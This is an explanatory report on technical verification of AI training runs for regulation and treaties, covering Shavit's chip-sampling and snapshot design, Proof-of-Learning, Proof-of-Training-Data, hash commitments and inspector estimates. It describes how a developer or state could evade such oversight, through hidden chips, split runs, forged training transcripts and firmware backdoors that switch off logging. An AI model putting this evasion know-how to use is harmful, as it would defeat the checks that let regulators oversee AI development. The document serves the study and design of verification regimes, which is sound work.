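# Verifying that an AI training run complies with regulation: unsolved technical problems, leakage of trade secrets, and cost

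## What verifying a training run means, and what regulators rely on now

Verifying AI training means checking a developer's claims about how it made a model. The claims may concern the amount of computation used, the training data, the methods, or the finished model's abilities. A government may want these checks to enforce its own law on companies in its territory, or to confirm that a rival state is keeping to a limit both have agreed to.

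Verifying that a training run complies with regulation requires checks on the run itself, because inspecting the data centre or testing the finished model is not enough. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for such checks, observes that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, gives three reasons why testing the finished model falls short: a developer may never release the model, a dishonest developer may recognise the test and doctor the answers, and some rules concern a model's history, which its behaviour may not reveal.

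### How a run proceeds

A large model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. The developer's software takes a small portion of the training data, called a batch, has the model make predictions on it, measures the error, and calculates how to change each weight slightly to reduce that error. The result is the gradient, *g*. In the simplest version, the software then replaces the weights *w* with *w* − *ηg*, where *η* is a small step size. Practical versions also keep running averages of past gradients, called the "optimizer state". A large run repeats this update on new batches thousands or millions of times, over weeks or months.

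The weights of a large model don't fit into the memory of one chip, so developers split them into shards and store one on each chip. Every update to the model changes all the shards. Developers periodically save a checkpoint, a full copy of the weights and the optimizer state, so that they don't lose weeks of work in a crash. The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. This total is the number of chips multiplied by the seconds they run and the operations each chip performs per second.

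Verification is conceivable because training is nearly repeatable. The same checkpoint, batches, settings and random seed produce nearly the same new weights, with small differences because chips round their results and don't always add numbers in the same order. Another party could therefore check a record of the run, called the training transcript, by repeating part of the run and comparing the results. The transcript contains the code, settings, seed, checkpoints and data in the order it was used. Together these are a complete recipe for the model, so sharing them risks exposing trade secrets.

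### Prover and Verifier

The literature uses two terms from computer security: the Prover, which trains the model and has to show that it complied, and the Verifier, which checks. In the domestic case, the Prover is a company and the Verifier is a regulator that can demand records and impose penalties, much as financial regulators do. In the international case, the Prover may be a whole state answering for its companies, and the Verifier another state or an international body. Shavit cites the START treaties as a precedent, under which Russia let American inspectors examine randomly chosen missiles in exchange for the same certainty about American ones. The international case is harder for the Verifier because a state can order several firms to pool their chips for a forbidden run, and harder for the Prover because it has reason to fear that inspectors will steal secrets.

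Shavit assumes a particular kind of cheat, the covert adversary, who would gladly break the rule but only if it can still appear compliant. That is a convenient assumption. Such a Prover can't simply turn the inspectors away, since everyone would read a refusal as a confession, and the Verifier only has to detect violations, not make them impossible. Write *p* for the chance of detection, *F* for the penalty and *G* for the gain that the Prover expects. Cheating doesn't pay when

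*p* × *F* > *G*.

If a forbidden model is worth $2 billion to a company and the penalty *F* is $10 billion, any probability of detection *p* above 20% is enough to deter it. If the penalty is $1 billion, even certain detection is not enough. This assumes that the company keeps its gain after detection; a regulator who can take the model away needs a smaller fine. Between states, there is effectively no fine. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls, breaking the agreement in return and, at the extreme, attack, all of which also hurt the state that uses them. The Prover may therefore doubt that the Verifier would impose *F*, and the Verifier has to compensate with a higher *p*. The model doesn't apply to a state that no longer cares whether it appears to comply.

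### Four questions

Baker and colleagues divide the Verifier's task into parts that amount to four questions:

- Is the record authentic, that is, did the Prover carry out the run that it describes?
- Does the recorded run meet the rule? An honest record can describe a forbidden run.
- Did the Prover declare every large run on the chips that the Verifier knows about?
- Does the Verifier know about all the chips?

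An invented case shows why a Verifier needs all four answers. Suppose a treaty forbids any run above 10²⁶ FLOP without approval. A company, Norland, declares one run that used 8,000 chips for 90 days, each averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, for a total of about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Verifier repeats sampled parts of the run and gets the recorded results, so the record is authentic. The total is a quarter of the limit, so the run meets the rule. Logs and power readings account for every hour of the 8,000 chips, so they did nothing else. These findings are correct, but Norland also has 40,000 chips of the same type in a warehouse abroad, which it bought through an intermediary, and over the same 90 days they complete a run of about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the Verifier had known about the warehouse, Norland could have claimed those chips were idle, submitted a false record for them, or declared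 the larger run and hoped that nobody would check the total.

A Prover who means to cheat will look for the check least likely to catch it, so Baker and colleagues conclude that a regime's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest check. If three checks each catch 95% of violations and a fourth catches 20%, the regime as a whole catches about 20%. They make an exception for a Prover who spreads the violation out. Norland might do 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of a training run on known chips that it reports as idle, and another 6 × 10²⁵ on hidden chips. Each part is below the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the run totals 1.2 × 10²⁶. Baker and colleagues propose setting the threshold for each check at half the limit, or 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so that both parts are large enough to detect.

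These methods are not meant to catch every violation. "Large-scale" training in their paper means thousands of high-end chips running for several months, and the methods would often struggle to tell a small violation from noise. They think a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data could be verified, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because breaking that rule would take only a little computing. The Verifier would not be certain either, and they suggest it might accept 90% confidence.

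### Confidence, secrecy and cost

Shavit sets three requirements for any practical system. It must withstand cheating, even by government hackers with large resources. It must not carry a high risk of leaking the weights, training data or settings. It must also be affordable, including the cost of hardware changes and the running costs of both the Prover and the Verifier.

Verification is easier if it can give up confidence, secrecy or low cost. If the Prover hands over its transcript and the Verifier repeats the whole run, confidence is about as high as it can be, but the Verifier then has the model and has paid for the training a second time. If the Prover merely states its total FLOP, nothing leaks and the cost is trivial, but the Verifier has to take the figure on trust. A zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true that reveals nothing else, is meant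 to provide both confidence and secrecy, but it requires much more computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning (further training that changes only a small added part of the model) takes two to four minutes on a data-centre chip for models of 3 to 13 billion weights. This is about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

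The conflict between verification and secrecy is worse when the parties are rival states. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that inspections which expose technical detail could speed up the transfer of technology between competitors and so intensify the race that an agreement was supposed to calm. A neutral inspector could look at everything and report only the verdict, but Petrie and colleagues doubt that the major powers would find one they all trust. They propose sealing an auxiliary processor in with each AI chip. Together, these processors would confirm a statement such as "this model took less than *X* FLOP" without revealing the actual figure.

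### Fixing a record without showing it

Most of the proposals use a hash function, a cryptographic tool that turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. To make a commitment, the Prover hands over the fingerprint early and keeps the data. The Prover can't later replace the data without changing the fingerprint.

In a toy example, the "hash" of a number is the remainder when its square is divided by 97, and four batches of training data are the numbers 12, 25, 31 and 40. Their hashes are 47, 43, 88 and 48. Neighbouring hashes are then joined and hashed again, so 4743 gives 03 and 8848 gives 53. Joining those two results gives 0353, which hashes to 61. This is the Merkle root, a single number that commits the Prover to all four batches.

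Later the Verifier asks for the third batch. The Prover shows 31, along with 48 and 03, the two hashes needed to recompute the top hash. The Verifier hashes 31 to get 88, combines 88 with 48 to get 53, and combines 03 with 53 to get 61, the top hash the Prover committed to. The Verifier does this without seeing the other three batches. If the Prover shows 32 instead of 31, the result is 94, which doesn't match. With a million batches, the Prover would have to supply only 20 hashes.

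The toy example is not secure. The numbers 31 and 66 have the same hash, so a dishonest Prover could swap one for the other. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair for the hash functions used in practice. A Prover also mixes random digits into data that an outsider might guess, so that the Verifier can't discover the data by hashing every candidate until one matches.

A Prover can commit to a false record, but cannot change it after learning which parts the Verifier will check. This makes random spot checks useful. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing all traffic in and out of a data centre and shows how to calculate the chance of detection. If a fraction *f* of the records is false, *k* random challenges hit at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ. With 0.1% of records false, 3,200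 challenges give a 96% chance of detection, however many records there are. If only one of a million records is false, the same number of challenges would find it about once in 300 attempts.

### What regulators have in late 2026

Regulators still depend on what developers report about themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom in April and found that all three relied on self-reported compute figures, with no independent technical means of checking them, though the American order it examined was no longer in force. Newer American measures add more outside review than technical checking. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, though government bodies may verify the claims, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and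 colleagues, 2026). Illinois will require yearly independent audits, but only from 2028, and federal safeguards remain largely voluntary, according to *United States*, a survey of the new duties by Tam, a lawyer. California has begun to regulate who may audit AI companies but does not require any company to be audited, and the audits it envisions assess internal controls and processes, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. On 3 December the White House announced that the signers of its voluntary accord had agreed to hire external auditors of model safety by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Even a new proposal for slowing AI down, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), begins with companies logging their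 own chip-hours for an auditor to check, and it concedes that the basic version would not hold up under the pressure to cheat that a real slowdown would create.

### How far to trust the evidence

Work on stronger methods ranges from sketches to running code. A paper design such as Shavit's can show that its parts would together be enough to verify a training run if each worked, but not that each does work. Shavit says that if the open problems prove unsolvable, the design will have to change or guarantee less. Cankaya and colleagues give more engineering detail, including where each device would sit on the network, and estimate the cost of a demonstration device, but they don't report on one in operation.

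Experiments are better evidence, but only for the conditions they tested. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) tested a system that writes a signed record of every update during training, on language models of 100 million to 2 billion weights. With the system on, a run at the top of that range took at most 1.19 times as long. This result doesn't establish the overhead for much larger models. GPT-3 already had 175 billion weights in 2020, and frontier runs involve thousands of chips, hardware failures and restarts that small tests don't. The practical version of the system also assumes that the trainer can't forge or alter disguised software running on the trainer's own machine. That assumption may be good enough for a research leaderboard, one of the uses the paper proposes, but it looks unrealistic against a government.

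Cryptographic prototypes usually rest on sound mathematics, but they may not scale up by several orders of magnitude or prove what the regulator needs to know. In security tests, one successful attack refutes a claim that a chip is safe, while a failed attack may only mean that the attackers ran out of time. Models of hidden training are only as good as their assumptions about chips and algorithms. Legal texts establish what companies must do but are not evidence that they comply. Historical cases show that rivals have tolerated intrusive inspection, but of missiles and uranium, which cannot be copied the way digital files can. Cost estimates for devices that no one has built need the widest margins of error.

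Ansari grades 20 hardware mechanisms by maturity, from "currently deployable" (working prototypes or products exist) through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative". Ansari rates the mechanisms that a treaty would need most, including on-chip metering of compute and cryptographic proof of training, as the least mature. The grades are based on a reading of the published literature, not on tests of the devices.

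## A complete design on paper: sampling chips and matching them to training records

Shavit's 2023 framework covers the whole process from the chip factory to the finding that a run complied. Later proposals reuse many of its parts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, cites Shavit on tracking chips, proving how a training run went and re-running declared work. Shavit's framework is meant to show that nobody has used a large number of AI chips for a forbidden run. The Verifier can't directly observe that no such run took place, so it picks chips at random and makes the Prover account for the work each one did.

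### From the chip to the verdict

At random moments, the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, briefly freezes it and takes a weight snapshot, which is a copy of the shard of the model's weights in the chip's memory. The timing has to be random because a Prover who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot.

The copy goes into the Prover's own storage, so the Verifier doesn't receive any weights. The firmware also computes a hash of the copy. It either keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the Verifier trusts. In the second case, the chip can't resume work until the server confirms receipt. The Verifier can later demand the copy and use the hash to check that the Prover handed over the right one.

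A snapshot is useless to the Verifier on its own, since it is only a long list of numbers from one shard of a model. But a different run is extremely unlikely to produce the same list. The Prover therefore keeps a transcript of every run and reports, for each snapshot, the hash of the transcript that led to it. Inside a sealed "trusted cluster", the two parties check that the transcript leads to the snapshot and that the rules allow the training it describes. The Prover has to do this for small runs too, because one shard doesn't reveal the size of the run it came from.

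Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips, either in the data centre or at a neutral site. They check that each chip's serial number matches the one they requested, which also confirms that the Prover hasn't secretly sold the chip. They read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. Shavit considers physical inspection necessary because a Prover with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its remote reporting, but most such attacks should leave visible damage.

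To draw the sample, inspectors need a registry of who owns each chip. An international consortium would count chips at the factories and track them through cutting and packaging. The last holder would be responsible for any that went missing. The registry would link each finished chip's ID to an owner, who would have to report resales and losses. The random inspections would test whether the registry was still accurate.

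### How the guarantees depend on one another

Removing any part of the design leaves the Prover a way to cheat:

- Without the registry, the chips in Norland's foreign warehouse never enter the sample, and inspecting every known chip would not help.
- Without snapshots, an inspector could hold the right chip and have no evidence of what it did last month.
- Without physical inspections, the Prover could disable logging on the chips it uses for the forbidden run, and nobody would look at them.
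- Without a reliable check on transcripts, the Prover could attach an innocent record to an incriminating snapshot.

More inspections can make up for some weaknesses. If inspectors recognise a doctored chip only half the time, sampling about twice as many chips restores the chance of detection. But if the Prover can make false transcripts that always pass, or turn off logging with a hidden firmware switch, the Verifier will get the wrong answer however many chips it inspects. The probabilities below assume that every part works, which a paper design can't show.

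### How many chips to inspect

The number of chips *s* that the Verifier must inspect in each monitoring period is

*s* ≥ [ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*)] × (*T*ₘ / *T*),

where *q* = (*H* / *aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ)).

The symbols are:

- *p*, the chance of detection that the Verifier wants
- *H*, the size of the run in FLOP
- *a*, the FLOP that one chip can perform in a day
- *T*, the length of the run in days
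- *C*, the number of chips the Prover owns
- *f*, the average number of snapshots per chip per day
- *T*ₘ, the length of a monitoring period in days, which is also how soon after the end of the run the Verifier wants to detect it

The quantity *q* (a shorthand added here) is the chance that a single inspection finds evidence. The Prover needs at least *H*/*aT* chips to finish in time, so a randomly chosen chip took part with probability at least *H*/*aTC*. A chip that took part saved at least one snapshot with probability 1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ). All *s* inspections find nothing with probability (1 − *q*)ˢ, and the formula gives the *s* that makes this small enough. The factor *T*ₘ/*T* accounts for runs that last several monitoring periods and are therefore inspected several times.

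One row of Shavit's table concerns a projected model that needs *H* = 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, trained by a Prover with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, or *a* = 8.64 × 10¹⁹ a day, so the run takes about 114,600 chip-days. Finishing in 30 days takes 3,820 chips, or 3.82% of the stock. If each chip saves an average of 0.1 snapshots a day, the chance that it saves at least one in 30 days is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%. Multiplying 3.82% by 95% gives *q* = 3.63%.

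For 90% detection, *s* is ln(0.1) / ln(0.9637), or about 62 chips every 30 days. That is about 758 a year, while the table gives 771. Replacing ln(1 − *q*) with −*q*, a common approximation for small *q*, gives the table's figure, so the table was probably calculated that way.

The Verifier thus inspects fewer than 1% of the chips each year. Smaller runs take many more inspections to catch. For the same stock of chips, the table gives 24,300 inspections a year for a run the size of GPT-3 (about 3 × 10²³ FLOP), but only 60 for a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

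The guarantee behind these figures covers only runs that reach 2*H*. A snapshot from before the run reaches *H* does not prove a violation, because the Prover could still have stopped within the limit. To catch every run above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Verifier therefore has to set *H* at half that figure, which doubles the number of inspections.

The Prover gains little by changing how many chips it uses and for how long. Using fewer chips for longer makes any one inspection less likely to find evidence, but the run faces more rounds of inspection, so in this example the chance of detection falls by at most about half a percentage point. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely, because more chips carry evidence.

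Snapshots slow training if the other chips have to wait while one saves its weights. With 3,820 chips and 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, the run is interrupted about once every four minutes. If each interruption lasted one second, the run would lose 0.4% of its training time. A run on 100,000 chips would have 10,000 interruptions a day and lose almost 12%. The Verifier could reduce the frequency to 0.01 snapshots per chip per day, but would then need about 2,800 inspections a year in the worked example instead of 758. The reduction is worthwhile for the largest runs, since they need few inspections anyway.

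### Inspectors for the whole world

Shavit suggests that an international Verifier should treat all the world's chips as a single stock, because a state could have its companies pool their chips. The estimate assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and the same run size, snapshot rate and 90% chance of detection within 30 days. The formula gives about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. The rate of 1,000 is an assumption that depends partly on bringing the chips to a central place.

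The calculation can be repeated with 2026 figures. Only *a* × *C*, the combined speed of all the chips, matters in the formula, as long as inspectors sample chips in proportion to their speed. Chips can therefore be counted in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same peak speed. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch's data, gives 2.6-fold growth between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. At that rate the total would have been near 32 million by mid-2026.

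Training runs have also grown. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to a summary of trends by Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists an H100's speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, and its *AI Chip Sales* reports that major laboratories now widely train in 8-bit. The table below uses that speed for the two newer stocks. Only the figure of 232 is Shavit's; the others are calculated from the formula.

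| Chips worldwide | Inspectors for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP | For 10²⁶ FLOP | For 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit's assumption (10 million fast chips) | 232 | 23 | 5 |
| End of 2025 (20 million H100-equivalents) | 302 | 30 | 6 |
| Mid-2026 (32 million H100-equivalents) | 484 | 48 | 10 |

Most of Epoch's chip estimates could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, so the figure of 484 could be anywhere from about 320 to 730. If the cheater trained in 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at half the speed, half as many inspectors would be enough.

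If the limit is fixed, the inspection work grows as fast as the stock of chips. With the stock growing 2.6-fold a year, enforcing a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 1,260 inspectors by mid-2027 and 3,270 a year later. If the limit rose in step with the largest runs, which Epoch says have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, the number of inspectors would fall by almost half each year. But a regulator may not be able to raise the limit that way, because better algorithms make it possible to train an equally dangerous model with less computing.

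Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, its main rival. A random sample would therefore send inspectors to American data centres about seven times as often as to Chinese ones.

### The registry behind the sample

All these figures assume that the registry is complete. This is plausible for new chips because so few companies are involved in making them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. They consider it feasible to track every new AI chip from the factory onward.

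The chips already sold are harder to trace. The nearest public equivalent of a registry is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which estimates ownership from company disclosures and analysts' reports. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026) estimated China's computing power, including smuggled chips and remote access, by two separate methods. Both gave about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk was confident of the figure only to within a factor of ten. Estimates like these can't replace a list of serial numbers, because they don't identify individual chips for inspectors to examine.

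A chip's owner may also not be its user. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, but rented them from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. By the same arithmetic, about 500 inspections a year would be enough to catch a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a fleet that size. But the registry would lead inspectors to the cloud company, which may not have the customer's training transcript. A workable regime would need to put duties on the customer too.

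### Proof-of-Training-Transcript

The hardest part of the design is checking that a transcript is the true record of how a snapshot was trained. Shavit calls a procedure for this check "Proof-of-Training-Transcript". A false transcript counts as a spoof only if its data or settings differ substantially from the true ones, so changing a handful of examples does not make it a spoof.

The procedure must accept a true transcript with probability above 1 − δ₁, where δ₁ is small. It is "*J*-efficient" if checking takes at most *J* time. It is "*F*-hard" if no method that takes less than *F* time can produce spoofs that pass with probability above 1 − δ₂.

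If δ₂ were 0.01, a procedure could count as hard even though spoofs passed 98% of the time. To reject at least 90% of spoofs, δ₂ has to be 0.9. If sampling finds an incriminating snapshot with probability 0.9 and the procedure then rejects the spoof with probability 0.9, the chance of catching the violation is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Shavit's appendix instead gives the Verifier's certainty as at least 1 − *p* − δ₂, which makes sense only if *p* and δ₂ there mean the chances of missing a violation.

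Proof-of-Learning, an older idea for a similar problem, is meant to prove who owns a model. The company that trained the model has the full training history, while a thief has only the finished weights and perhaps the training data, but not the order in which it was used. To claim ownership, the thief must invent a history, and gains nothing if that costs more than training a model honestly.

Proof-of-Training-Transcript is harder because the cheater is the company that trained the model. Suppose Norland trained a model partly on forbidden code for cyberattacks. It has every true checkpoint, so it only needs to replace the forbidden batches with harmless-looking ones that appear to lead from one checkpoint to the next. If the model is valuable enough, Norland may also spend more on the spoof than it spent on the training run.

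Some spoofs are easy to block. A Prover might falsely claim that a snapshot shows the model's random starting weights. It might also report one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last ended. The Verifier can block both by requiring every run to start from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed.

A stronger defence is to make the Prover commit to its settings and data before training begins, with the chip's firmware recording their hash. The Prover doesn't yet know what the snapshots will contain, so it can't prepare a false record that ends in them. But this doesn't work easily for reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, because the training data includes the model's own attempts, which don't exist before training begins. This is a serious limitation because reinforcement learning is now standard in training frontier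 models.

The Verifier can also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does. This may deter a covert adversary even if no test is perfect, since the Prover has to submit its transcript without knowing what the Verifier will look for.

The Verifier has only one shard of the weights from each snapshot, so a Prover might try to match that shard and invent the rest of the model. Shavit argues from intuition, without a proof, that the invented parts would need a believable training history of their own and would have to produce exactly the right inputs for the real shard. Researchers had already fooled versions of Proof-of-Learning with false transcripts by 2023, and Shavit left a secure and efficient procedure to future work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) still describes much the same goal, and the possible methods it lists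 include re-running segments of training and testing whether checkpoints have memorised recent data.

### What has changed since 2023

Shavit also leaves open how the firmware would find the weights, since different programs store them in different parts of a chip's memory. The firmware could record the regions the Prover identifies, together with the compiled program, so that someone can check the claim later. A more intrusive option is for a server the Verifier trusts to check and sign every program before it runs. Baker and colleagues warn against relying on a cluster's labelled inputs and outputs, because a Prover could hide the real weights or data inside harmless-looking files, or generate training data within the cluster. They suggest the software could sign a log of the data for the Verifier to check later. That would make the software's job easier, but the later check would still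 have to identify the real weights and data.

There has been more progress on telling AI training from other work, such as climate modelling. Ansari reports that classifiers using signals such as power draw, network traffic and memory use have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. However, the customers in those tests weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on disguised workloads. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats classification as a separate task from measuring computing power or checking a model's data, with its own technical requirements. Until a reliable method exists, some chips have to be exempt from logging, so Shavit's guarantee applies only to the chips the Prover lets the Verifier monitor.

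Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. Scher and Thiergart rate snapshots on individual chips as moderately feasible within one to five years, and think they are probably worth trying on existing chips even without strong security. Devices outside the chip, such as power and network monitors, might cover the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether they could cover every case.

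Shavit expected old chips to matter less as newer ones appeared. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the chips sold by mid-2026 will make up about 15% of the total two years later. But they will still be able to compute as much as before. 1% of them, or 320,000 H100-equivalents, could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about nine days at full rated speed, or about a month at a third of that speed.

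The last problem is whether the Verifier can trust whoever writes the firmware. A chipmaker has to sign the logging software, and it might help its own government by adding a secret way to turn logging off. Shavit recommends open-source designs for the part of the chip that checks the firmware, so that the Verifier can look for such backdoors. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues now recommend two of these designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra, for their proposed auxiliary processor. Even with a published design, the Verifier still needs to know that the manufactured chip matches it. A rival state has the most reason to worry about this, because the companies that design the leading AI chips are mostly American.

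## Experiments on checking a training record by re-running parts of it

The most direct way to check a training record is to load one of its checkpoints, repeat the next stretch of training and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues turned this idea into a complete procedure in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), two years before Shavit's framework appeared. They wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model, and to catch faulty or dishonest machines when strangers share the work of training. Later proposals for regulators also rely on re-running training, so they have the same main difficulty, which is that two honest runs rarely give exactly the same weights.

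### Proof-of-Learning

The Prover trains as usual and saves the weights every *k* steps. It also records the settings, the examples in each batch and a hash of those examples. It encrypts the record so that only the Verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it. The Verifier then:

1. tests whether the initial weights follow the random distribution that the Prover named (a Prover that started from an existing model has to supply that model's record too);
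2. measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next;
3. picks the *Q* largest movements in each epoch, which is one full pass through the training data;
4. re-runs those segments from their starting checkpoints, with the recorded data and settings;
5. accepts the record if every result lies within a distance δ, the tolerance, of the recorded checkpoint.

Jia and colleagues chose the largest updates because honest updates tend to be small and because they expected a forger's errors to show most clearly in large ones.

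Jia and colleagues tested the procedure on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, which trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps each. If the Prover saves a checkpoint every 12 steps and the Verifier re-runs one segment between checkpoints per epoch, the Verifier repeats only 3% of the training. But because the examples come in a new order every epoch, the Verifier would see about 99.8% of the dataset across the 200 segments, according to their formula. If a language model were trained in a single pass through its data, re-running 3% of the training would show the Verifier only 3% of the data.

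### Why honest runs differ

The tolerance can't be zero, because re-running a segment doesn't always give exactly the recorded weights. Computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101.

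AI chips keep more digits but have the same problem. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. In 32-bit arithmetic, the total is about 23.3828144 if the chip adds them in that order, and 23.3828125 if it adds 0.2 before the longer number.

Several things change the order in which numbers are added during training. A chip divides each large sum among thousands of threads that run at the same time, and delays in fetching numbers from memory affect which partial sums finish first. Chips of different types have different numbers of processing units, so their kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations, divide the work differently. Chips that combine their results over a network may also add them in a varying order. Srivastava and colleagues used the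 same software version, random seed and software settings for repeatable results on three types of Nvidia chip, and the chips still produced different models.

Each training step starts from the weights that the last one produced, so small differences between the original run and a re-run build up. Jia and colleagues measured the difference on a scale where 1 is the distance between two models trained independently from different random starts. Re-running a single step of ResNet-20 gave an error of 0.001. Re-running all 78,000 steps, with the same initial weights and the same data in the same order, gave an error of 0.955. An honest repeat of the whole run therefore ended almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would, which is why the Verifier has to check short segments, each starting from a recorded checkpoint.

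### The room that a tolerance leaves

The tolerance has to be larger than the differences between honest runs, or the Verifier will accuse honest developers. But a larger tolerance also lets more false records through.

In an invented example, a model has a single weight, which moves from 0.500 to 0.540 in an honest training segment. Repeats on other chips end between 0.538 and 0.542, so a tolerance of 0.002 accepts every honest record. Suppose the Prover also trained on undeclared data, which moved the weight to 0.546. The Verifier re-runs the segment with the declared data, gets 0.540, and rejects the record because the difference of 0.006 exceeds the tolerance. If noisier chips had required a tolerance of 0.010, the false record would have passed.

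Real models have far more weights, and the Verifier reduces all their differences to one distance. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), which examines whether a company can prove that it removed someone's data from a model, notes that several different checkpoints may therefore fall within the tolerance. Each additional weight increases the effect of loosening the tolerance. With 100 weights, doubling it multiplies the volume of acceptable results by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Saving checkpoints less often makes the problem worse because honest runs can drift further apart over longer segments.

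Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as training the model. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that later researchers produced false records that passed the check and took less computation than honest training. Proof-of-Learning therefore fails at its own aim, which was only to stop forgeries that take less computation than training. A regulator needs more than that, because a company like Norland may be willing to spend more on the forgery than it spent on the run. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists making Proof-of-Learning robust against cheats and scaling it to large models as unsolved problems.

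### Proof-of-Training-Data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a stricter goal: a "Proof-of-Training-Data" should expose a false account of the training data even if the Prover puts as many resources into the forgery as is practically possible. Shavit's Proof-of-Training-Transcript would also have to verify the settings. They assume that the Verifier may see the full transcript and will keep it secret.

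The protocol has to rule out two kinds of deception. A Prover might find a second, innocuous dataset that actually produces the same final weights, or it might report checkpoints that training on the declared data never produced.

To prevent the Prover from finding a second dataset, Choi and colleagues take away its choice of initial weights and data order. The Prover hashes every item in the dataset, *d*₁ to *d*ₐ, joins the hashes to a 32-bit number *r* of its own choosing, and hashes the result to get a seed:

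*s* = H(H(*d*₁) ∘ H(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ H(*d*ₐ) ∘ *r*).

Here H is the hash function and ∘ means joining end to end. A public random-number generator turns the seed *s* into the initial weights and the order of the data. The number *r* lets the Prover run several experiments on the same dataset. If the Prover changes even one character in one item, the seed changes, and with it all the initial weights and the entire data order. To cheat, the Prover would therefore need an altered dataset that still produces the same model from these different initial weights and in this different order. Choi and colleagues argue informally that finding such a dataset is impractically hard for ordinary neural networks. They acknowledge that the argument fails for some simple models, such as linear ones, where every starting point leads to roughly the same final weights.

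The seed doesn't show that the Prover actually trained on the data. For that, Choi and colleagues use a side effect of training: for a while after a model trains on a text, it predicts that text better than comparable texts it has never seen. The usual measure of prediction error is called the loss. For an item *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they define a memorisation score:

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out data − loss on *d*.

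The held-out data is the items at the end of the random order, which the Prover must leave out of training. The Verifier measures how much *M* rises between the checkpoints before and after a segment. Suppose that the average loss on held-out data falls from 3.25 to 3.20 during a segment, while the loss on one article in that segment falls from 3.24 to 3.05. The article's *M* rises from 0.01 to 0.15. The loss on an article from another part of the run might fall from 3.24 to 3.19, which would leave its *M* at 0.01.

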